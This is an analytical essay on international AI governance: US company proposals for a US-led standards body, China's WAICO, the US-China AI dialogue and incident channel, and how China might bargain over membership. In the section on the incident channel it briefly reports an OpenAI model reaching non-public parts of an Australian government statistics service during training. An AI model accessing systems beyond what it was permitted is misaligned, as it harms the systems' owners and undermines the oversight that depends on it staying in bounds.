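It was unclear whether the Trump administration would want China to help set global guidelines. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told Fox Business that the United States and China might agree on new cyber standards, because neither wanted "rogue actors" to misuse AI. But he expected the results to be "a little bit limited", since each country still had to protect itself from the other.

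Five weeks later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke to government leaders at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France. According to one unnamed source who spoke to CNBC, cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed cooperating without China on access to the most advanced models and on trade in chips and components. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with "the international democratic community", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Hassabis did not mention China there, but the word "democratic" probably excludes it.

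PYMNTS writes that the executives as a group wanted China left out and compares the result to "a kind of NATO for AI". That is hard to reconcile with what Lehane had said in May, and it doesn't match OpenAI's account of the lunch, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a forum with "globally accepted standards for testing" and a place for nations to cooperate. On this evidence, Amodei demanded China's exclusion, and it is unclear whether the others agreed.

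Altman gave more detail in a Financial Times article on 1 July. He proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent experts and others, which would set standards and assess what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he modelled the forum on aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA. The forum would also make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", wording that neither invites nor excludes China.

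Access to American models would give countries a reason to join, but the companies can't promise it by themselves. In June, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access made Anthropic temporarily withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Governments that saw this might reasonably doubt the value of access that Washington could cut off.

Checking compliance would be another problem. Inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but companies train AI models in data centers that outsiders see little of, so a laboratory could break the rules in secret. Brookings is more concerned about voluntary standards, which it calls only a suggestion. It points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted, which damages their access to financial markets.

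On 21 September, at the start of the week of the UN General Assembly, OpenAI again called on the United States to lead an international coalition on AI standards (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*).

Lehane would include China, Amodei reportedly would not, and the other proposals mostly leave the question to the body's founders. All of these proposals came from companies, which have a commercial interest in facing one set of rules instead of many. No government has published a draft with a membership clause or a voting rule, so it is not yet clear who could refuse China membership or set the terms of its entry.

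### What governments have set up

| Body | Members | What it can do | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica (December 2025) | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Coordinate supply chains for minerals, chips and AI infrastructure | Outside |
| AI Opportunity Statement (June 2026) | 35 signatories | Nothing by itself; it is a joint statement | Outside |
| Network of AI safety institutes (November 2024) | Ten founders, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union | Compare methods of testing AI models | Not a founder |
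| UN scientific panel (August 2025) | 40 experts who serve as individuals | Assess the evidence on AI | Supports a central role for the UN |
| UN Global Dialogue (August 2025) | All UN members | Hold discussions | Takes part as a UN member |
| WAICO (agreement signed July 2026) | 38 signatories | Coordinate policies and standards; train and advise | Founder and host |

Pax Silica is the most developed of the American groups. Its seven founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The State Department leads it, and it aims to secure supplies rather than make AI safe. Inviting China would be odd, since the group is presumably meant largely to reduce dependence on Chinese materials and factories.

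The network of institutes is closer to what Lehane described. Its members are mostly government bodies that test models or study how to test them, and they can't make a company hand anything over. China could probably join a network like this without changing any law, if the members wanted it there.

China already belongs to the UN, so it did not have to negotiate terms of entry to the Global Dialogue, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly created the dialogue and the scientific panel in the same resolution. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that neither can produce binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Beijing nonetheless prefers to work through the UN. On 28 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the UN to have the central role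 in a fair system of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

### The organization China designed

In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), together with a 13-point plan for governing AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in the same city, with the UN Secretary-General present. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026).

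More countries signed over the next month. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, and the total had reached 38 by mid-August. It seems to have stayed there for a while, as Guo still gave the number of founding members as 38 in November, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026).

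Signing does not make a country a full member. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first to ratify. WAICO still needed two more, which should not be hard to find among 37 other signatories.

Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to:

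- match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it;
- help members build up their own skills and capacity;
- coordinate members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- encourage joint research and open-source development;
- promote global governance in line with the UN's work, and cooperate with other organizations.

Nothing on this list gives WAICO the power to inspect a laboratory, test a model or check whether a member keeps its promises. It may coordinate safety rules but does not impose any. Magliveras thinks WAICO could later adopt binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find them hard to ignore. That is possible, but the signatories have shown no sign of wanting it, and many of them probably joined for the technology and training.

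WAICO has a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat. Two thirds of the members must be present for the Council to decide anything. It tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if only those 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. If all 38 voted, China would need 12 other members to vote with it to block one.

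Magliveras warns that the threshold for entry into force is so low that if only three countries had ratified, two would make a quorum and one vote in favor could be enough to pass a decision. Two thirds of two votes means both, so this could happen only if the other country abstained. The worry is still fair, because an organization of three could adopt budgets and procedures that later members would have to accept.

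China gave itself no veto in WAICO, but it will have a good deal of influence as founder and host. Members' contributions follow the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, and may be adjusted for ability to pay. The Council may also accept money from companies and individuals, so Chinese AI companies could help finance it. A member can leave with a year's notice.

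Any state can join with the Council's approval, but there are no published criteria for approval. The United States could in principle apply, but in Beijing's view Taiwan could not, because the agreement opens membership to "states" and makes no provision for "economies" or customs territories.

Beijing presents WAICO as an answer to American policy. Xi said at the opening of an AI conference in Shanghai in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country", according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. He also criticized "overstretching" the concept of national security, evidently meaning American restrictions on technology. A Chinese position paper released the following week argued that countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own paths of development. A body with inspectors would be hard to reconcile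 with that principle, wherever it was based.

### A letter telling countries to choose

The American and Chinese groups share members, and some officials in Washington want to end that. The State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement against "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". According to ChinaTechNews.com, the draft had no date, did not mention China or WAICO, and had not gone out by 19 August.

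Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (1 September 2026) says Washington had "reportedly warned" the signatories that they could not belong to both camps, and quotes the same line. The letter may have been sent by then, but Caixin could equally have been describing the draft. The article adds that neither side is a settled bloc yet, which seems right. A country can sign an American statement about opportunity and a Chinese agreement about training without contradicting itself, and most would presumably rather not choose.

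If Washington did insist, it would become harder to turn any of its existing groups into a body that included China. Countries that had just given up WAICO to stay on good terms with the United States would be unhappy to see Beijing invited in.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States have made more progress on AI with each other than in any larger group. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

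The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), did not quite match. The White House called the arrangement the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would happen "by November". Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese statement kept "AI".

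The incident channel has a bigger gap, because neither government has said what counts as an incident. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. Nothing published so far shows whether the United States would have to tell China about a similar case on a Chinese server, or how China should respond. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

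The American agenda for the next exchange was more ambitious. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to discuss human authority over important decisions and checks on advanced systems before their release. China's public summary listed neither subject. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date, and there is no public sign that the exchange took place by the end of the month. They may have met privately or delayed the exchange.

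Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year and followed new friction over American limits on AI chips. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump rejected global rules and warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

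BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, saying the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That claim needs better evidence, because the Chinese account of the meeting mentions no such agreement, and it would be surprising for Beijing to leave out a success on a subject Xi had raised himself. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

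Shenzhen is weak evidence that China wants international rules and the United States does not. Xi asked for "communication and coordination", which commits China to very little, and the organization China has built cannot verify anything. Neither government has offered to let outsiders examine its own companies' models.

Trump's position makes it unlikely that his administration will found an AI regulator with inspectors. A body that publishes voluntary standards, or a wider network of testing institutes, would fit his position more easily. The United States and China already plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). If the United States invites China into anything in the next two years, it will probably be something of this kind. An IAEA for AI would most likely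 have to wait for another president, or for an accident serious enough to change Trump's mind.

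## What would China demand of such a body, and what might it concede?

China has not published terms for joining a US-led AI body, and nobody has offered it membership of one, so any account of its demands is inference. Chinese officials and scholars have said a good deal about what they want from AI governance in general, and China's conduct in other institutions shows which of its stated principles it held out for. Where the statements and the conduct differ, the conduct is probably the better guide, because a speech at the UN commits China to very little.

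### What Chinese officials and scholars ask for

At the meeting that launched the UN's Global Dialogue, Chinese Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that countries of every size should take part in decisions about AI "on an equal footing" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). He said that developing countries needed a larger voice, that the UN should be the "main channel", and that governments should stop stretching the idea of national security. He also offered to work with other countries on aligning their governance rules and technical standards.

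Later statements add detail, mostly about sovereignty and access to technology. At the dialogue's first session in July 2026, Ambassador Jia Guide asked for a focus on building countries' capacity and defended their "digital sovereignty", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), issued at that month's Shanghai conference and reproduced by Jiemian, proposes international trade rules for AI and "inclusive" cooperation on supply chains. A 2026 paper from Fudan University calls security risks a "bottom-line issue" but gives development equal weight, and argues that poorer countries should have AI they can afford.

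China has been flexible about the UN. WAICO, its own organization, operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026). China also agreed to a separate AI dialogue with the United States. When a reporter asked whether this marked a change of position, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel and called the dialogue part of building a relationship with the United States based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). So China probably wouldn't insist on a UN agency. It seems to object to a few other governments deciding for everyone, which a Chinese position paper calls "small-circle governance", according to Fudan University's summary. A compromise might copy the IAEA, which is legally independent but reports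 to the UN.

That link would also protect China. Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the IAEA can investigate and report a violation but leaves punishment to the Security Council and individual governments. Russia used its position on the council to shield Syria from stronger penalties over chemical weapons. If an AI body also referred violations to the council, China could veto any council penalty against itself, and so could the United States. These vetoes might make the arrangement easier for both countries to accept, but they would also make it much weaker.

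These statements use equality in two senses, equality among all countries and equality between China and the United States. In June 2026 the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning said that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). In September Xi told Trump that China and the United States, as the two major countries in AI, should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other (Guangming Online, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete*, 2026). Beijing can hold both positions, as it does at the UN, where it supports equal votes for all members in the General Assembly and has a veto in the Security Council.

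### The demands the record points to

China would most likely ask for the same rank as the United States. Since 1971 it has held the same rights as the other permanent members of the Security Council, and in the test-ban talks it insisted on settling the inspection vote directly with the Americans. The companies' phrase "US-led" is therefore a problem in itself. China might accept an American headquarters or a first director from the United States. It would probably refuse a charter that gave the United States a permanent chair or a vote that China lacked.

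China would also want a guaranteed seat on the governing board. The IAEA reserves seats for the countries "most advanced" in nuclear technology, and an AI body could reserve seats for those most advanced in AI without naming them. Countries would then disagree about which test to use. China would do badly if the founders weighted votes by computing capacity, and better if they used model quality or the number of researchers. If it were sure of passing, it would have little reason to care which test they chose.

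The voting rule for inspections would matter more than the seat. Suppose a board has 25 members, 14 of them the United States and its allies. With a simple majority, those 14 could approve an inspection of China without any other votes. The test-ban treaty's ratio of 30 votes in 51 would require 15 here, so they would need one vote from outside the group. A two-thirds rule would require 17, and China could then block an inspection with eight other members. Judging by its past bargaining, China would ask for two thirds and might settle for something like 15.

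China would almost certainly begin by insisting that Taiwan cannot be a member. It would be unlikely to give way in a body of sovereign states, but the record suggests that it would accept Taiwan in a body that admitted "economies", provided Taiwan used a name such as "Chinese Taipei", sent lower-ranking representatives and joined no earlier than China did.

Excluding Taiwan would be harder for the founders to grant than it was at the IMF, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. A body that tracked chips would need to know how many left the factory and where they went. One option is to follow the IAEA, whose inspectors work in Taiwan even though it is not a member. For AI, the United States could collect the records and share them with the body, because its export rules already cover many chips made abroad with American technology.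 But Taiwan would again have duties without a vote, this time as one of the most important suppliers in the system.

The founders could also admit Taiwan before China applies. Already being a member helped Taiwan keep its place in the Asian Development Bank. This might work here too, but it could also delay China's entry by years.

China would want to limit inspections by leaving out military AI, choosing which civilian sites to offer, and approving each inspector. It obtained equivalent terms for nuclear inspections at the IAEA. WAICO's charter also leaves out military AI. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first spoke of "any" military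 decisions and then of "major" operations, which is much narrower, and he described no way for either side to check on the other. Such an agreement may be about as far as China would go on military AI, and quite possibly as far as the United States would.

Protecting commercial secrets would be another reason to limit inspections. An inspector who measures uranium can't take it away, but one with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, might copy them. American companies would want this protection as much as Chinese ones.

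China's main material demand would probably be relief from American export controls on chips. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs complains in *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) that digital supply chains "are deliberately severed". Global Times reported that the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade talks. The same negotiators could therefore easily link safety promises to chip licenses, though no public document shows that they have.

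China would have good reason to want relief from chip export controls early and in a form that is hard to reverse. It bargained hard for permanent normal trade relations with the United States and still faced steep tariffs from 2018. China would concede less for a chip license that the next Commerce Secretary could cancel than for relief written into law, though Congress seems unlikely to pass such a law.

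### What China might offer

Incident reporting looks like the easiest concession, because China has already agreed to the principle. It has accepted an incident channel with the United States, and the Shanghai chair's statement supports global mechanisms for crisis management and emergency response. But as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. China would probably report accidents that affect other countries more readily than failures inside its own laboratories, which could embarrass the company or ministry responsible.

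Shared tests would also require China to give up little, at least for published models. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so foreign institutes can test them without asking. China would make a significant concession only if it let outsiders test models before release, or models that companies keep to themselves. Each side could sensibly start by running the same tests on its own models and comparing results. American and Chinese specialists rehearsed inspections for a nuclear test ban together in the 1990s, although that treaty never took effect.

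China might list some data centers for inspection, as it lists civilian nuclear plants. Inspectors could count the chips, check electricity use against the declared workload and read the operator's logs. But if China chose every site, inspectors would learn very little about its other data centers. A better rule would require each member to list every civilian data center above a certain power capacity. The largest sites use hundreds of megawatts and are hard to hide from satellites, so members would notice an obvious omission. China has not accepted such a rule for its nuclear plants, so the founders should not assume it would accept one for data centers.

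Of the possible concessions, matching domestic rules to common standards has the most support in both China's speeches and its record. Ma offered to align rules and standards, and in the 1990s China copied most of the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list into its own law. But it took 21 months to publish its missile list, and then left out the strong presumption against exporting complete missiles. In an AI agreement, the equivalent might be a Chinese law that required the agreed safety tests but did not stop a company from releasing a model that failed them. The founders would need to read the law's operative clauses as well as compare the lists of tests.

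A limit on how powerful models may become would be much harder to get. China signed the nuclear test ban once its laboratories had done much of the testing they wanted, while India refused a treaty that would have frozen its program at an early stage. If the United States is ahead when the limit takes effect, China's position will be closer to India's. China might accept an equal limit set above what both countries have reached, but it would probably reject one that preserved an American lead.

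### Three ways to set it up

The founders could invite China to help write the charter, form a closed group and admit China later on special terms, or persuade China to follow the rules without giving it a seat. The bargaining model gives a rough way to compare these options.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose membership is worth 100 to China, and the founders would lose 10 in influence and technology by admitting it without concessions. The founders gain one unit for each unit China concedes, and the two sides split the surplus evenly. In the last row, China gets chip licenses instead of membership. The licenses are worth 30 to China, and the founders lose 10 by granting them.

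| Design | China's outside option | Acceptable concessions | Even split | Founders' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China helps to found the body | 40 | 10 to 60 | 35 | 25 |
| China joins later, with worse alternatives | 20 | 10 to 80 | 45 | 35 |
| China joins later, with better alternatives | 80 | 10 to 20 | 15 | 5 |
| China follows the rules without a seat | Kept either way | 10 to 30 | 20 | 10 |

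On these numbers, founders who keep the group closed and wait get 35 if China's alternatives get worse and 5 if they get better, against 25 for inviting China now. Waiting is the better choice only if the founders think there is more than a two-thirds chance that China's alternatives will get worse. That threshold would be higher if the calculation also counted the harm from the years when China is outside the rules.

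If China were a founder, the other founders would get promises from the country they most want to bind after the United States, and developing countries would find the body easier to join. But China could delay the drafting. The test-ban talks took more than two years, and China spent much of that time defending peaceful nuclear explosions. An AI charter that needed Beijing's agreement would probably have weak inspections, strong language on sovereignty and no membership for Taiwan under that name. Washington may not want to negotiate such a charter. According to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), the Trump administration's AI Action Plan treats diplomacy mainly as a way to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

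**Allies could form a closed group that China joins later.** They could agree faster and write stricter rules. When China applied, they could also demand extra duties, as WTO members did, perhaps yearly reviews or inspection of sites that other members need not open. But China accepted such terms in 2001 in exchange for secure access to markets it depended on, and an AI group would need to offer something comparable. American models would be a poor offer because China has its own, but chips would be a better one. Any special terms should state when they end and what replaces them, since WTO members are still arguing about a dumping clause that partly expired in 2016.

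If entry required consensus, a single founder could prevent a bargain, a risk the table leaves out. The founders as a group might be satisfied with 35 while one of them demanded 70, which would make a bargain impossible if China's outside option were 40.

**Rules without a seat.** China could agree to follow some of the body's rules without joining it, as it did with the missile regime. The United States could license some chips in return for safety tests, incident reports or security standards at Chinese laboratories, and withdraw the licenses if China broke its word. China would get no vote on the rules and no confidential information about weaknesses in other members' models. Such a deal could start quickly because it needs no charter, but its gains would be modest. China gave five sets of export promises between 1991 and 2000, and American officials kept finding sales they thought broke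 them. China would also have little reason to defend rules it had no say in when another country broke them.

China would concede less under the first two designs if joining meant leaving WAICO. Suppose WAICO is worth 15 to China. If China can belong to both, it keeps those 15 whether or not it joins the American body, so it would still concede up to 60 as a founder. If it must leave WAICO, its outside option rises from 40 to 55 and it would concede at most 45. The even split falls from 35 to 27.5. The State Department's draft letter, as described in *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), warned other countries that joining China's framework would probably exclude them from the American coalition. Applying that rule to China would make it harder to persuade China to join. It is also hard to imagine Beijing leaving an organization headquartered in Shanghai.

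Linking the two bodies would be easier. WAICO's Council can grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organizations, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. An American-led body could therefore attend WAICO's meetings as an observer, and offer WAICO the same status, before anyone settled the question of membership.

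### Who has leverage in December 2026?

The United States has more to offer China on computing than on anything else. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy, AsiaOne reported.

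The gap in hardware seems large. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. He has an interest in saying the controls work, but Beijing's complaint about severed supply chains suggests they hurt.

Chinese demand for the chips on offer is weak, however. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200. Possible reasons include that Chinese companies find domestic chips good enough for many uses and that Beijing is discouraging purchases to protect its own manufacturers. In either case, offering more H200s wouldn't win many concessions from China. Better chips, the machines to make them or rented computing abroad would win more, but Washington is least willing to offer those.

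Beijing may also see disagreement within the American government as a reason to wait for the American position to change. AsiaOne reports that Bessent described differences between the Treasury and Commerce departments over chip restrictions, then played them down.

China's open-weight models also improve its outside option. Science and Technology Daily (2026), an official Chinese newspaper, reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models, though that figure can include many downloads by the same developer. It also credits models such as DeepSeek with high performance at low cost. Governments that can run a capable Chinese model on their own computers have less reason to join an American body for access to American models. This advantage may not last, because future models will need computing power that the November restrictions make harder to get.

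WAICO has 38 signatories but is a weaker alternative than that implies. It can't supply advanced chips, has no power to check anyone's models and, in early November, still needed two more ratifications to take effect. Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not endorsed Beijing's new institutions, even as they used its products and attended its seminars. The signing ceremony two months later made part of that judgment out of date, but Basu's broader point, that these countries want to deal with several powers at once, still seems right. WAICO gives China a respectable alternative if a Western body excludes it, which has some diplomatic value but would not help much in a chip shortage.

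Neither government can dictate terms. The United States can slow China's laboratories, but if China stays out, the body won't cover the models those laboratories build. China can refuse to join without losing any access it now has, so only new penalties or offers would change its calculation. On present evidence, the most likely bargain in the next year or two is limited Chinese promises in return for limited American chip licenses, and either side could end it at short notice.

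### Early or late?

The case for leaving China out at first rests mostly on what members can do before a rival joins. Allies can exchange information about a model's dangerous abilities without giving it to a competitor. They can also agree on real inspections and test them on one another. Members have the most influence over a country before it joins. The IAEA gave China a lasting board seat first, which left little to trade for inspections, and then waited for China to offer them. Davis's finding that organizations rarely expel members also supports waiting, because a mistake made at the founding is hard to correct.

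The best reply is that a strict agreement among allies would mostly bind the governments they worry about least. China stayed out of the IAEA for its first 26 years, and near the end of that time it gave Pakistan a basic bomb design and highly enriched uranium. Membership might not have prevented this, since the agency's rules were loose. But a similar absence would do more harm in AI, where a few months can separate one generation of models from the next. Exclusion would also support Beijing's argument for its own organization. A Chinese institute's study, summarized in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026), already contrasts WAICO's openness with American export controls and exclusive groups.

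Those who want China included from the start can argue that it usually defends rules that suit it, and that it can't easily dismiss a rule as foreign if it helped write it. The test-ban talks gave China a corps of specialists, and it has announced no nuclear explosion since signing the treaty, even though the treaty never took effect. Joining early would also let China accept common standards without appearing to give in to an American demand.

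But China could take part in the negotiations and still not join, even if the founders weakened their charter to satisfy it. It helped draft the International Criminal Court's statute and then voted against it. Concessions might not reduce rivalry either, since WAICO will exist whatever the founders do. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that Beijing increasingly uses the phrase "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership.

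American reliability is a problem in both cases. Wasil recounts that Iran accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief, and that the United States left the agreement in 2018, two years after it took effect. China would have to consider that a later American president might keep China's concessions but withdraw the chips.

The argument for early membership seems stronger for incident reports and common testing methods than for sharing detailed findings about how to misuse a model or giving access to the best chips. The first two are most useful when the largest developers all take part, and they reveal little that a rival could exploit. The founders could include China in those two immediately and publish the conditions for the rest. They would give up some bargaining power, but China would know from the start what it had to do, and no member could quietly add a new condition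 each year.

### Where the nuclear and trade comparisons fail

Nuclear inspectors check whether uranium has left a plant by measuring what remains. But copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who later checks the file will find nothing missing. Even a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

Chips are easier to count, and some proposals would track them much as the IAEA tracks uranium. But 100,000 chips at a declared site can run a search engine one week and train a dangerous model the next. A count shows how much computing power the owner has but not how it was used, so inspectors would also need records of the computation that the operator could not falsify. Companies can also rent chips in another country, so a list of sites in China would miss some of the computing that Chinese laboratories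 use.

Any fixed limit would also go out of date. Suppose researchers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year (again an invented rate). A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years, and a rule that applied only above 50,000 chips would no longer cover it. The amount of uranium in a bomb has changed far more slowly. An AI body would have to revise its technical thresholds often, and China would want a vote on each revision. The export-control groups update their lists, but they do so by consensus.

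China's entry into the WTO took 15 years, which would be far too slow for an AI body. Even the test-ban talks lasted longer than several generations of AI models. Negotiators who wrote detailed obligations for particular models would probably finish after those models were obsolete. They would do better to agree on a procedure and leave the details to a technical committee, which would make seats on that committee worth competing for.

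The NPT could also sort countries by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, but AI has no equivalent event. Recognizing the United States and China as "advanced AI states" when the body is founded would suit both of them, and it would give India much the same grievance it has had about the nuclear treaty for decades.

Breaking trade rules does different harm, and to different people, than breaking AI rules could. China kept taxing exports of raw materials for three and a half years after the first complaint. Foreign manufacturers lost money, but the WTO's slow procedure eventually ended the tax. A ruling that late would do little good if a model had already helped someone make a weapon, or if its weights were already public. Trade deals also have exporters on each side who will lobby for them, while fewer companies would make money by letting inspectors into their data centers.

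Wasil adds that the IAEA's founders had seen atomic bombs used on cities. When he wrote in 2024, experts disagreed about whether and when AI would pose a comparable threat. The leaders of both countries have since accepted that AI incidents deserve a direct channel, but they have not said publicly what would count as an incident. Without some agreement about the danger, governments will find it difficult to agree on how much sovereignty to give up to prevent it.
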